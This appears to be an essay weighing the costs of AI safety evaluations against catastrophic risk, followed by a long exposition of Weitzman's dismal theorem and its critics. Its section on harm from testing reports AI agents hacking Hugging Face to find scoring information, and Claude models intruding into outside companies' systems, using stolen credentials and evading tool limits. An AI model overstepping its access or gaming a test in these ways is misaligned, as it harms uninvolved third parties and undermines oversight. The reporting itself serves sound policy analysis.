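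According to the same document, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That was expensive, but it does not belong in the total, because the cost of an evaluation shouldn't include precautions the developer would need anyway. The effort began in April, before the testing accidents came to light, and Anthropic undertook it mainly because its models had become attractive targets for attackers. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, made a similar point about OpenAI, telling Fortune (2026) that constant monitoring of agents' logs was basic practice.

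### Harm from the testing itself

Tests of dangerous abilities can do damage, especially because testers often switch off a model's safeguards to see what it can do. The Hugging Face attack grew out of a test of hacking skill. About 700 agents took part, apparently looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

Anthropic's models gained access to outside companies' systems in four cases during security evaluations, because an evaluation partner had left a supposedly simulated environment connected to the internet. Fortune (2026) reported in July that in one case, 15 real systems installed a software package from the test during the hour or so it was online. One of those systems belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then obtained and used. In another case, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded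 that the system was not part of the exercise. None of the companies affected in the cases announced in July had noticed the intrusion before Anthropic told them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute had similar trouble in a test where it deliberately allowed internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

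Milder cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data behind a fee or access token, and evading limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. Some of these events happened during ordinary internal use, so they should not all be blamed on testing.

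Finding and preventing such accidents also takes money and time. To look for more cases, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, but found nothing else as serious. It paused some of its evaluations and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

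Any estimate should include these harms because they fall on people who never agreed to the test. But testing itself causes only part of the harm. Better isolation could have prevented the accidents that came from a misconfigured environment, so the estimate for a future evaluation should count the expense of that isolation plus whatever risk remains. And a developer that skipped the test would still have a model capable of breaking into companies, but would know less about the model.

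### What a late release costs the developer

The Future Society's estimate leaves out the cost of delaying a release, although it assumes that staff would spend more than five months evaluating the largest models. If the release had to wait until they finished, the delay would cost far more than their salaries.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It would be a mistake to charge that whole amount to each day of delay, because customers go on paying for the existing models. The developer loses only the extra revenue that the new model would have brought in:

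lost revenue = days of delay × (daily revenue with the new model − daily revenue without it)

Outsiders can't observe this difference, but Anthropic's growth gives a generous estimate. Its revenue rose by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, or roughly $59 million a day. Some of that growth must have come from new customers for older models and from more computing capacity. If new models had accounted for all of it, they would have brought in about 32% of the third quarter's revenue.

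| Share of revenue that the new model adds | Lost in one week | Lost in eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $13 million | $104 million |
| 10% | $129 million | $1.0 billion |
| 32% | $414 million | $3.3 billion |
| 100% (the mistaken calculation) | $1.3 billion | $10.3 billion |

Even in the first row, one week of delay costs more than all the computing, staff and auditors priced above. A developer therefore has a much better case for objecting to the cost of an evaluation if it delays a release.

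However, lost revenue is only a rough guide to what everyone loses. A developer that sells less also spends less on running its models, so its profit falls by less than its revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss in that quarter. Some customers will buy later. Others will buy from a competitor, so the developer loses the sale but society keeps at least part of the service's value. But customers often value a service at more than its price, and they lose that extra value while they wait.

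Many evaluations also don't have to delay a release. Developers can test early versions of a model during training, or run tests while other staff prepare the product for sale. The Illinois audit covers a company's compliance each year and doesn't require any model to wait. The calculation should count only the time between the date the model would otherwise have been ready and the date the evaluation allows its release. The loss is limited to that delay if later models still arrive on schedule, but it keeps growing if they all slip as well.

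### Wider losses from delay

Critics of safety rules often argue that delay harms people who never buy the product. Suppose a new model would help scientists develop a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year. If a one-week evaluation delayed the drug by a week, about 190 more people would die. The Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million, so the loss would be about $2.7 billion, more than 1,000 times the price of the $2 million test in the earlier example.

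This argument is sound if the wait for the model is what delays the drug. Often the delay comes from clinical trials, manufacturing or approval instead, and a week saved at the start may be lost later. Developers can also let selected researchers use a model before releasing it to everyone. Anthropic already gives some partners early access to models with reduced safeguards, so it could do the same for medical laboratories. Both responses weaken the argument without defeating it. Some useful discoveries will come from people no developer would have thought to select.

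Analysts should weight forgone benefits by their probability, just as they do catastrophic losses. A critic who multiplies the harm of a catastrophe by a very small probability should also multiply the value of a possible cure by the chance that it would be found and that a delay for evaluations would make any difference.

There is another difference between the two. Delay postpones benefits, while a large enough catastrophe could end them. Suppose AI's benefits are worth the same amount every year, a catastrophe would wipe them out for twenty years, and an evaluation postpones them all by four weeks. The delay costs one thirteenth of a year's benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least

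(1/13) ÷ 20 = 1/260

This requirement is much stricter than the one for the $2 million test with no delay, which had to lower the chance of a $10 billion loss by only 1 in 5,000. But the calculation favors the critics, because it leaves out the deaths the catastrophe would cause and assumes that one evaluation delays every benefit of AI. If the evaluation delayed only a hundredth of the benefits, the required reduction would fall to 1 in 26,000.

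Competition can also reduce the safety benefit of a delay. If a careful developer waits while a careless one goes ahead, customers may move to the more dangerous model, which could even increase the total risk. For example, if the delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe from the careful developer's model by 1 in 1,000 but raises the chance of one from the rival's model by 1 in 2,000, half of the safety benefit is lost.

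A law that binds both companies removes much of this problem, which is a reason to prefer legal requirements to voluntary ones. Anthropic has said that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a verifiable way to coordinate its pace. Foreign developers outside the law's reach remain a concern, although a delay of a few days will not erase a lead of several months. Any developer can also abuse the argument by describing its competitors as the careless ones. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, so a developer should offer some evidence that its rival is worse.

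Small developers object to compliance costs because some are the same for everyone and so take a larger share of a small budget. The Future Society estimated that the smaller model's share was 19 times the larger one's. If such costs keep new companies out, customers lose the lower prices and better products that those companies might have offered. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. This suggests that they can afford the audits, but they might also have endorsed the bill because they expected the audits to burden smaller rivals more.

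The current state laws largely avoid imposing these costs on smaller developers. California reserves its stricter duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). For a company just above that threshold, a $3 million evaluation is 0.6% of revenue. Illinois likewise requires audits only of large developers. The complaint about cost is stronger in Europe, where the lower computing threshold can cover companies with much less revenue.

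### Which costs have an upper limit

A cost is easier to weigh when its upper limit is known, because a regulator can ask whether the benefit would justify even the highest plausible cost.

| Cost | Available figure | Plausible upper limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | About $400,000 for METR's inquiry | Yes, a budget can set one |
| Staff and outside auditors | About €464,000 to €1.05 million per model | Yes, though scarce experts could raise their fees |
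| Studies with human participants | $640,000 in pay in the example above | Yes, the study's design sets it |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 per model | Yes |
| Disclosure of secrets | None | Not a clear one, if a leak gives away the model itself |
| Developer's lost revenue | $13 million to $414 million a week in the examples above | Yes, if the delay has a time limit |
| Medical and other benefits forgone | Depends on the model | Only if the delay has a time limit, and even then informed people may disagree widely |
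| Ground lost to careless rivals | None | No, if a rival's model could cause a catastrophe |
| Harm from testing | Real intrusions, without a public total | No |

Most of the capped costs are small, and a time limit would also cap the developer's lost revenue. If a law allowed evaluators at most eight weeks, a company of Anthropic's size would lose at most about $3.3 billion on the generous assumption used above. If the government could withhold approval indefinitely, nobody could calculate a maximum in advance. But with a time limit, evaluators might have to stop before they finished, and a developer might gain by cooperating slowly.

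A deadline cannot limit the damage if a dangerous model escapes during a test or a careless rival takes the lead. These losses are as open-ended as the catastrophes that evaluations are meant to prevent. An analyst who gives great weight to extreme outcomes when estimating the benefits of testing must therefore also give them weight when estimating the costs. Otherwise the calculation would favor any test, however dangerous.

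## Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Assuming a worse disaster makes a test easier to justify, but worse disasters are usually less likely. If the probability falls faster than the harm grows, the most extreme outcomes add almost nothing to the expected loss, and the analyst can ignore everything beyond some point. If the harm grows faster, the expected loss depends on the worst outcome the analyst includes. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the harm will grow faster whenever losses have no clear limit and people have to learn the odds from experience. His main example was climate change, but the argument uses almost no climate science.

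### How fast probabilities fall

A tail is thin if the probability of an outcome falls exponentially or faster as the outcome gets more extreme, and fat if it falls more slowly. Adult height has thin tails, and no adult on record has reached twice the average. Wealth has a fat tail, and the richest people own more than a million times the average. The standard example of a fat tail is a power law, in which each doubling of the outcome divides its probability by the same number.

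Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared a power law with a normal distribution (a bell curve) as models of how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. He set both curves to give a 50% chance of at least 3°C of warming and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

| Warming of at least | Power law (fat tail) | Normal (thin tail) |
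|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

The curves are similar for the outcomes that scientists know most about, but at 10°C they differ by a factor of 20,000. An analyst who chose the bell curve out of habit would have dismissed a danger with a probability of more than 1 in 100 under the other curve.

Economists define fat tails in different ways. Weitzman's 2009 definition, used here, includes the lognormal distribution, whose tail falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law. Conte and Kelly (2021) call such a tail "heavy" and keep "fat" for power laws. The difference matters little here because the tails in Weitzman's argument are power laws.

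### How much a loss hurts

Expected loss in dollars counts every dollar equally. But a family that can barely buy food will value an extra $100 more than a rich family will, and a catastrophe could make almost everyone poor. Economists allow for this by converting consumption into utility, a measure of how well off people are. The most common conversion assumes constant relative risk aversion:

*U*(*c*) = *c*^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

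Here *c* is consumption and α is relative risk aversion, which measures how steeply the value of an extra unit rises as consumption falls. (If α is 1, economists use the logarithm of *c* instead.) The value of one small extra unit, called marginal utility, is *c*^(−α). With α = 2, people whose consumption falls by half value an extra dollar four times as much as before. If it falls to 1%, they value the dollar 10,000 times as much.

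The word "constant" means that people's attitude to a gamble depends only on the percentages at stake. Someone with α = 2 who faces even odds of consuming $50,000 or $150,000 would settle for a certain $75,000, well below the average of $100,000. If all the amounts were ten times larger, the same person would settle for $750,000. Weitzman considers 2 a plausible value for α, based on a wide range of studies.

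In this formula, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero if α is above 1. With α = 2, utility is −1 when consumption is 1, −100 when it is 0.01 and −10,000 when it is 0.0001.

### Weitzman's argument step by step

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption today is set to 1, and future consumption is uncertain. Weitzman asks how much people today would give up for one extra unit of consumption guaranteed in the future, whatever happens. That unit is worth most in futures where consumption is lowest, so he uses its price to measure the cost of uncertainty.

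Apart from a discount for time, the price is the average of *c*^(−α) over all possible futures. The argument is easier to follow using *y*, the natural logarithm of future consumption. If *y* is 0, consumption stays the same, and if *y* is −4.6, it falls to 1% of today's level. The value of an extra unit is *e*^(−α*y*), which rises exponentially as *y* falls.

Suppose first that *y* follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a known standard deviation *s*, which measures how widely outcomes spread. The price of the guaranteed unit is then *e*^(α²*s*²/2). With α = 2, the price is 1.6 if *s* is 0.5, 7.4 if *s* is 1, about 3,000 if *s* is 2 and about 66 million if *s* is 3. It rises steeply with *s* but is finite for any known *s*.

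Weitzman's first premise is that they don't know *s* and have to infer it from a limited number of observations, which he thinks of as the findings of scientific and economic studies. Observations that land close together make a very large *s* less plausible, because that would be a coincidence if outcomes varied so widely, but no set of observations rules it out. With *n* observations, the weight on large values of *s* falls roughly as 1/*s*^(*n*+1), which is a power law however large *n* is.

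Next, the analyst has to average over all possible values of *s*. Weitzman (2007) works through this step in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, an earlier version of the 2009 paper. Mixing bell curves of different widths, weighted by their plausibility, produces a Student-t distribution. It looks almost like a bell curve in the middle, but its tails follow a power law. The table gives the chance of an outcome far below the average.

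| Distance below the average | Spread known | Spread estimated from 100 observations | Spread estimated from 10 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 820,000 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 10 standard deviations | 1 in 10^23 | 1 in 2 × 10^16 | 1 in 1.3 million |

More data help, but never enough to make the tail thin. With 100 observations, the estimated chance of an outcome 5 standard deviations below the average is only about four times what the bell curve implies, but at 10 standard deviations it is more than 6 million times what the curve implies. With any finite amount of data, the estimate is far above the bell curve beyond some point, because almost all the observations come from the middle of the distribution and provide little information about its edges.

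The last step compares how fast the probability density falls in the tail with how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption rises. With 10 observations, the density far out in the tail falls as the 11th power of the distance from the average. If *y* goes from −10 to −20, the density falls by a factor of about 2,000, while the value of an extra unit of consumption, with α = 2, rises by a factor of about 485 million. Each deeper stretch of the tail therefore eventually adds more to the average than the one before, so the price of the guaranteed unit has no limit. This result is called the dismal theorem. Discounting the future at a fixed rate doesn't make the price finite, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited amount is still unlimited.

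Weitzman credits part of this to the economist John Geweke, who showed in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) that expected utility under this formula is "fragile". A small change in the assumed distribution, or in what people knew beforehand, can decide whether it is finite. Michael Schwarz had proved in a 1999 doctoral thesis that estimating an unknown spread produces power-law tails under general conditions. So the result doesn't depend on the bell curve. It holds even for a distribution with firm edges, if nobody knows how far apart they are. It also holds for any constant α above zero.

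An analyst could make the answer finite by ruling out very large spreads from the start. Weitzman accepts this, but the answer then depends on how firmly the analyst ruled them out, which is a judgment that doesn't come from the data.

### From a guaranteed unit to a safety measure

Few safety measures deliver a guaranteed unit of consumption. *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman, 2013) gives a version closer to a real policy, in which a measure raises consumption by the same small percentage in every future, including the disastrous ones. A disaster that has probability *p* and leaves consumption at *c* adds an amount proportional to *p* × *c*^(1 − α) to the value of the measure. With α = 2, that amount is proportional to *p*/*c*.

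A disaster that leaves people with one ten-thousandth of their consumption is 100 times worse by this measure than one that leaves them with one hundredth, so it contributes less to the measure only if it is more than 100 times less likely. In the kind of tail Weitzman assumes, the probability falls as a power of the logarithm of the loss, and the logarithm only doubles between these two disasters. If the power is 3, the worse disaster is only 8 times less likely, so it contributes 12.5 times as much. A disaster worse than either would contribute even more.

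An AI evaluation that gave even slight protection against a tail like this would pass a balancing test at any price. Every rival measure that helped in the same futures would pass too, so the test could not help a regulator decide which to require. As the accidents during testing showed, an evaluation can also add to the tail. If the harm it prevents and the harm it adds are both unlimited, subtracting one from the other gives no answer.

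### Nordhaus's simpler version

The economist William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known models of climate policy, doubted that the theorem's conditions hold in practice, but he also made its logic easier to see. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) leaves out the observations and the unknown spread, and assumes that the probability density of consumption *c* behaves like *c*^*k* when *c* is close to zero. Near-total ruin is very unlikely when *k* is large, and the tail gets fatter as *k* shrinks.

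Utility behaves like *c*^(1 − α), so each level of consumption contributes an amount proportional to

*c*^*k* × *c*^(1 − α) = *c*^(*k* + 1 − α)

Adding up these contributions all the way down to zero gives a finite total only if the exponent is greater than −1. Expected utility is therefore finite only if

*k* + 2 − α > 0

For example, suppose that future consumption lies between 0 and 1 with density 2*c*, so that *k* = 1. The chance that consumption is below a given level is the square of that level, so the chance that it is below 0.01 is 1 in 10,000. An analyst who can't examine every outcome might ignore those below some cutoff, then lower the cutoff to see whether the answer changes. With α = 2, the expected loss of utility from outcomes above a cutoff ε is 2(1 − ε). With α = 3.5, it is 1.6(1/√ε − 1).

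| Cutoff | Chance of the ignored outcomes | Expected loss of utility if α = 2 | Expected loss of utility if α = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.98 | 14.4 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 million | 1.9998 | 158.4 |
| 0.000001 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1.999998 | 1,598.4 |

With α = 2, *k* + 2 − α equals 1, and the answer settles at 2. The analyst could have stopped at the first cutoff and been wrong by only 1%. With α = 3.5, the same expression equals −0.5, and the answer grows about tenfold with every row. By the last row, the outcomes the analyst ignores have a combined chance of only 1 in a trillion but account for almost all of the loss.

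Nordhaus calls the second pattern strong tail dominance, meaning that the answer never settles as the analyst considers more extreme outcomes. Under weak tail dominance, the tail affects the answer a good deal, but the answer eventually settles. He illustrates the difference with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years might mean keeping buildings 100 meters from the fault. If planning for rarer earthquakes hardly changes that distance, the planners can set a rule. But if the distance keeps growing, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best rule.

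His version also shows that the dismal theorem needs a tail that is fat enough for the level of risk aversion, not just any fat tail. The density 2*c* gives a power-law tail, since the chance of consumption falling to a given level shrinks by the same factor each time that level is divided by ten. Yet the expected loss is finite at α = 2.

Weitzman's tail passes that test easily because he applies the power law to the logarithm of consumption, not to consumption itself. In Nordhaus's terms, this corresponds roughly to *k* = −1, which makes expected utility unbounded for any α above 1. Much of the disagreement between the two economists is therefore about which quantity has the fat tail.

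The price of Weitzman's guaranteed unit is finite only under a stricter condition, *k* + 1 − α > 0, because marginal utility rises faster than utility falls. In the example with α = 2, this expression is zero, so the price has no upper limit, although it grows slowly, from 9.2 at the first cutoff to 18.4 and 27.6 at the next two. Because the same set of possible futures can have a finite expected loss and an infinite price for a guaranteed unit, anyone who cites the theorem should specify which of the two they mean.

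### Making the answer finite

Consumption can't fall to a billionth of today's level while people go on living and valuing what is left, because they would starve long before that. Weitzman therefore sets a floor *D*, a level of consumption at which people die, and gives death a utility of zero. With α = 2, the utility of living at consumption *c* becomes

*U* = 1/*D* − 1/*c*

He chooses the floor by asking how much extra consumption people would demand for accepting a small risk of death. He calls this rate λ, and it works like the value of a statistical life, measured in multiples of a person's consumption. At today's consumption of 1, death would cost a person 1/*D* − 1 in utility, and a small extra unit of consumption adds utility at a rate of 1. So

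λ = 1/*D* − 1, which gives *D* = 1/(1 + λ)

Weitzman estimates the value of a statistical life at about 100 times consumption per person, which puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. But he intends λ to cover something larger than one person's death, such as the end of civilization or of life on Earth as we know it, and suggests that λ is presumably much higher. His example of 1,000 puts the floor at about 0.1%.

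It is then possible to work out what share of consumption, *w*, a society would give up to remove a probability *q* of ruin. The most it would pay leaves it equally well off whether it pays and is safe or keeps its money and takes the risk:

(1 + λ) − 1/(1 − *w*) = (1 − *q*) × λ

Subtracting λ from both sides and rearranging gives 1/(1 − *w*) = 1 + *q*λ, and so

*w* = *q*λ / (1 + *q*λ)

With a 0.5% chance of ruin and λ = 1,000, *q*λ is 5 and the society would pay 5/6 of its consumption, or 83%. With λ = 100, *q*λ is 0.5 and it would pay a third.

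| λ | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Share paid to remove a 0.5% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

The second row is close to official practice. The Department of Transportation's $14.2 million is 200 times the consumption of someone who spends $71,000 a year.

The payment can never exceed everything the society has, which is more sensible than an infinite price. But the answer now depends on λ, and nobody has measured the value of a civilization. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, argues that every method of removing the infinity has this problem. An analyst can get a finite number by capping the losses, trimming the tail or changing the utility formula, but the number will depend heavily on details chosen with little evidence. Other ways of estimating what a society should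 pay give much smaller amounts.

The theorem's formal statement also uses λ. For any fixed amount of data, the price of the guaranteed unit rises without limit as λ grows, but it approaches its true value if λ is held fixed and data accumulate. A balancing test can therefore still work if people know a lot about a danger relative to how much they could lose.

### Where the theorem might apply

Weitzman did not think his theorem justified unlimited spending on safety. He warned against being so "overawed" by it as to give up cost-benefit analysis, or so "underawed" as to treat extreme outcomes as one more number to look up. By 2013 he was calling the infinite result absurd if taken literally, since no society would pay an unlimited amount to avoid emitting one ton of carbon dioxide. He thought the theorem was mainly useful as a warning that an analysis of a possible catastrophe has to examine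 the tail.

He also thought that analysts should decide case by case whether the theorem matters. His 2009 paper lists about half a dozen other dangers that might be comparable to climate change at their worst, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation, asteroids and "runaway computer systems". He discusses asteroids and genetically modified crops in detail and considers both less worrying than climate change. Astronomers know enough about asteroids' orbits and past collisions to estimate the chance of a large impact with some confidence. He relies on theory for modified crops, arguing that evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes, so a plant that people designed for their own purposes is unlikely to outcompete wild ones.

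Weitzman says nothing more about computer systems, but the same two questions apply to them. There is no record of past AI catastrophes like the one for asteroid impacts, and no accepted theory that limits the damage from AI as evolution might limit the damage from crops. Evaluations can produce thousands of observations of a model, far faster than climate scientists can observe a warming planet. But most of those observations show how the model usually behaves, and he argues that such data do little to establish the probability of something much worse.

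The size of the possible loss also matters. Weitzman excludes dangers that can destroy only a small part of what a society has, because the loss is limited however uncertain its probability. Many of the disasters that California's law covers are of this kind. A cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage would not bring a society's consumption anywhere near zero, so the dismal theorem gives no reason to abandon ordinary balancing when judging a test for that danger. The theorem is relevant to tests for outcomes that could ruin nearly everyone, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI systems.

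## Objections to the dismal theorem and what survives them

Economists accept the mathematics of the dismal theorem but dispute whether its assumptions fit any decision a government faces. Some object that Weitzman valued a guaranteed gain without modeling a choice of policy. Others think that the tail of the probability distribution is too thin to matter, or that no loss can be as bad as his utility formula implies. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) sorted the objections by the assumption they dispute and found only the one about utility convincing. He argues that even this objection leaves open how a society should value a catastrophe.

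### An infinite price does not mean unlimited spending

The theorem gives an infinite price for one small unit of consumption guaranteed in the future. Millner reports that Horowitz and Lange, and separately Karp, pointed out that an infinite price for the first unit doesn't determine how many units to buy.

Suppose people expect to consume as much in the future as they do today, except for a 1 in 100 chance that they will have nothing. They can store food now and be sure of having it later. With relative risk aversion of 2 and no discounting, the first crumb they store is infinitely valuable, because it might be all they have. Each further crumb is worth less, so they do best by storing about 13% of today's consumption. If the chance of having nothing is 1 in 1,000,000, they should store about 0.6%. Karp found that in a simple case like this, the best amount depends about as much on how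 people discount the future as on the probability of disaster.

Nordhaus adds that the theorem contains no policy, and that an infinite expected loss need not affect the choice between policies. If the worst asteroids would destroy the world whatever people did, they would add nothing to the value of a defense against smaller ones. Similarly, if an AI evaluation can only reveal whether a model helps with attacks that kill thousands, the chance that AI will end civilization in some other way is no reason to pay more for that evaluation.

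Millner replies that climate policy cannot offer the certain protection that stored food provides in the example. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that a catastrophe remains conceivable under a wide range of policies. He therefore treats a policy as changing the probabilities of different amounts of warming, and asks when the expected loss is still finite.

Let *T* be the amount of warming. For large *T*, suppose that its probability density falls as *T*^(−*g*) and that consumption falls as *T*^(−γ). A high *g* means a thinner tail, and a high γ means that damage rises steeply with warming. If η is relative risk aversion (written α in the previous section) and is above 1, the loss of utility grows as *T*^(γ(η − 1)). Multiplying the loss by its probability density gives

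*T*^(γ(η − 1) − *g*)

The total over all levels of warming is finite only if this power is below −1, which means that

*g* > 1 + γ(η − 1)

For example, if γ and η are both 2, doubling the warming quadruples the loss of utility. If *g* is also 2, the probability density falls to a quarter, which cancels the increase. But the range from 20°C to 40°C is twice as wide as the range from 10°C to 20°C, so it adds twice as much to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit as higher temperatures are included.

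| Relative risk aversion (η) | *g* must exceed, if γ = 2 | *g* must exceed, if γ = 6.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 14.4 |

Millner takes *g* = 2 from a simple model of how the climate amplifies its own warming. With that value and the γ = 2 used in Nordhaus's climate model, DICE, balancing works only if η is below 1.5. Weitzman's estimate of the damage implies a γ of about 6.7, which lowers the limit on η to about 1.15. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) puts the usual range for η at 1.5 to 4, so with *g* = 2 balancing fails across the whole range, even with DICE's lower γ.

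A policy can repair this only by raising *g*, which means making the worst outcomes rarer by a larger proportion than the milder ones. A measure that halved the chance of every amount of warming would leave *g* unchanged, as would an AI evaluation that caught half of all dangerous models regardless of how dangerous they were. If some level of spending raises *g* enough to meet the condition, society should spend at least that much. If no level does, the condition fails for every policy, and the only policy that could still be best is to give up everything. Millner's condition shows what analysts would need to know, but they cannot yet use it to settle a case because no accepted estimate of *g* or γ exists for AI.

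### How fat is the tail?

Weitzman derived his power law by assuming that people learn about the future only from a limited sample. Nordhaus objects that scientists estimated how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide mainly from physical principles, which can rule out some values without any temperature records. Millner found a related weakness in how Weitzman represented prior ignorance. Weitzman's formula already has a fat tail, while another standard method, which picks the least informative distribution available, gives a thin tail both before and after the data are taken into account.

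Nordhaus also tried to find an upper limit on warming. Ice from Vostok in Antarctica holds a 400,000-year record in which temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together. They did so partly because warming itself releases carbon dioxide, so attributing the whole relationship to the gas overstates its effect. The overstated figure can therefore serve as a ceiling, which is about 11°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide after an adjustment for the stronger warming near the poles. Nordhaus suggests ruling out anything above about 12°C, and cites a proof by Costello and colleagues that a firm limit removes the infinity.

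Weitzman has a good reason to doubt that the past sets such a limit. In 800,000 years of ice-core data, carbon dioxide never exceeded 300 parts per million and never rose by more than 25 in any 1,000 years. By 2011 it had passed 390, after rising by more than 25 in a single decade. He also worried that warming could release methane from frozen soils and the seabed, which most climate models left out. An AI developer relies on the past in a similar way when inferring the limits of a new model from the record of weaker ones.

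Physics may still limit how much the climate can warm by any given date. Millner explains that the more sensitive the climate is, the longer it takes to reach its final temperature. In his simplified model, the warming *t* years after a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide cannot exceed a constant times the square root of *t*, however sensitive the climate is.

But a limit on warming doesn't necessarily limit the loss. The usual models multiply output by a fraction that shrinks as the world warms but never reaches zero. Millner observes that in these models some consumption would remain even if the average temperature reached the boiling point of blood. If consumption would instead reach zero at some attainable temperature, and relative risk aversion is at least 1, then any chance of reaching that temperature, however small, makes the expected welfare loss infinite again, even without a fat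 tail.

Economic models often assume surprisingly mild damage at high temperatures. Weitzman calculates that in the DICE model, 10°C of warming would reduce output by only 19%, which over two centuries is equivalent to cutting annual growth from 2% to 1.9%. He contrasts this with a study of heat stress, which found that at 11 or 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours outdoors could kill a person. He acknowledges that Nordhaus never meant the DICE formula for such extremes.

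Nordhaus approached the loss more directly, using past economic disasters. He measured declines in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of his observations and by more than half in 1.1%. These disasters followed a power law with an exponent of about 4.2. By his rule, the expected loss is infinite only if relative risk aversion exceeds one plus the exponent, or about 5.2, which is well above the usual range.

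The evidence is less reassuring for the worst disasters. When Nordhaus looked only at declines of more than 70%, the exponent fell to about 2.4, which lowers the threshold to 3.4, inside Pindyck's range of 1.5 to 4. That estimate is imprecise, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. More seriously, the rest of the world could still trade and send aid in every one of these disasters, which might not be true in a global catastrophe. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, objects that Nordhaus assumes future catastrophes will resemble past ones, which is the kind of extrapolation Weitzman rejects.

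### Can a loss be infinitely bad?

Nordhaus's asteroid example shows the flaw in the standard utility formula. Suppose governments could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. The formula treats zero consumption as infinitely bad, so they should pay however small the chance of impact, even if it is 1 in 10^20. No society behaves this way, and one that did would be hard to defend, since the same money could prevent many likelier deaths.

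Pindyck removes the infinity by limiting marginal utility. He argues that an extra unit of consumption should become very valuable as people approach starvation, but not infinitely valuable. He compares two distributions of future warming, one with a thin, exponential tail and one with a power-law tail, each giving about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. He assumes that warming of *T* reduces consumption to 1/(1 + *T*) of its original level and that relative risk aversion is 2.

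The table applies his formulas. Each row assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising beyond a certain amount of warming. The last two columns give the average value of an extra unit, which would be 1 without warming.

| Value stops rising at | Consumption left at that point | Average value, thin tail | Average value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
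| 15°C | 6% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 30°C | 3% | 13.0 | 27.6 |
| Never | 0% | 13.0 | Infinite |

In the first row, the thin-tailed distribution makes protection more valuable because it gives moderate warming a higher probability. Its chance of at least 3°C is 22%, compared with 16% for the power law. Pindyck concludes that a thin tail can sometimes justify a stricter policy than a fat one. Similarly, a modest chance of a disaster that kills a million people may be enough to justify strict AI testing, even without proof that the tail is fat.

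But the fat-tailed column also supports Weitzman. The average value more than triples as the limit moves from 5°C to 30°C, and nobody knows what the limit should be. Weitzman calls infinity a "side show" that distracts from this lack of robustness. In his rough illustration, 10°C of warming stands for the death of humanity and has a 1 in 20 chance. If people value a statistical life at 200 years of income, each person would give up about ten years of income to remove the risk. Weitzman admits that the calculation is full of flaws, and says this is why an upper limit is so hard to set.

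Millner thinks this reply goes too far, because some bounded formulas give stable answers. He tests one with a parameter ν that controls how bad zero consumption is. As ν rises from 0.001 to 1, the price of a guaranteed future unit of consumption falls by a factor of about 100 million, but above 1 the price hardly changes. He suggests using values of ν above 1.

In Millner's example, however, getting that stability by setting ν to 1 lowers relative risk aversion at today's consumption to 0.8, well below the usual range. The formula therefore gives moderate answers about catastrophe partly because it assumes that people hardly mind ordinary risks either. Relative risk aversion of 2 at today's consumption would require ν to be 0.25, where the answer still depends heavily on the choice of ν.

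Millner also cites a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky. If utility has a limit and one policy is better than another, then there is a probability so small that changing the outcomes of events rarer than that cannot reverse the ranking. Vanishingly small chances therefore don't have to dominate every decision. But the theorem doesn't provide one probability that is small enough for every decision, and the worse the outcomes the limit allows, the smaller the probability may have to be.

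### Adding up different people's fears

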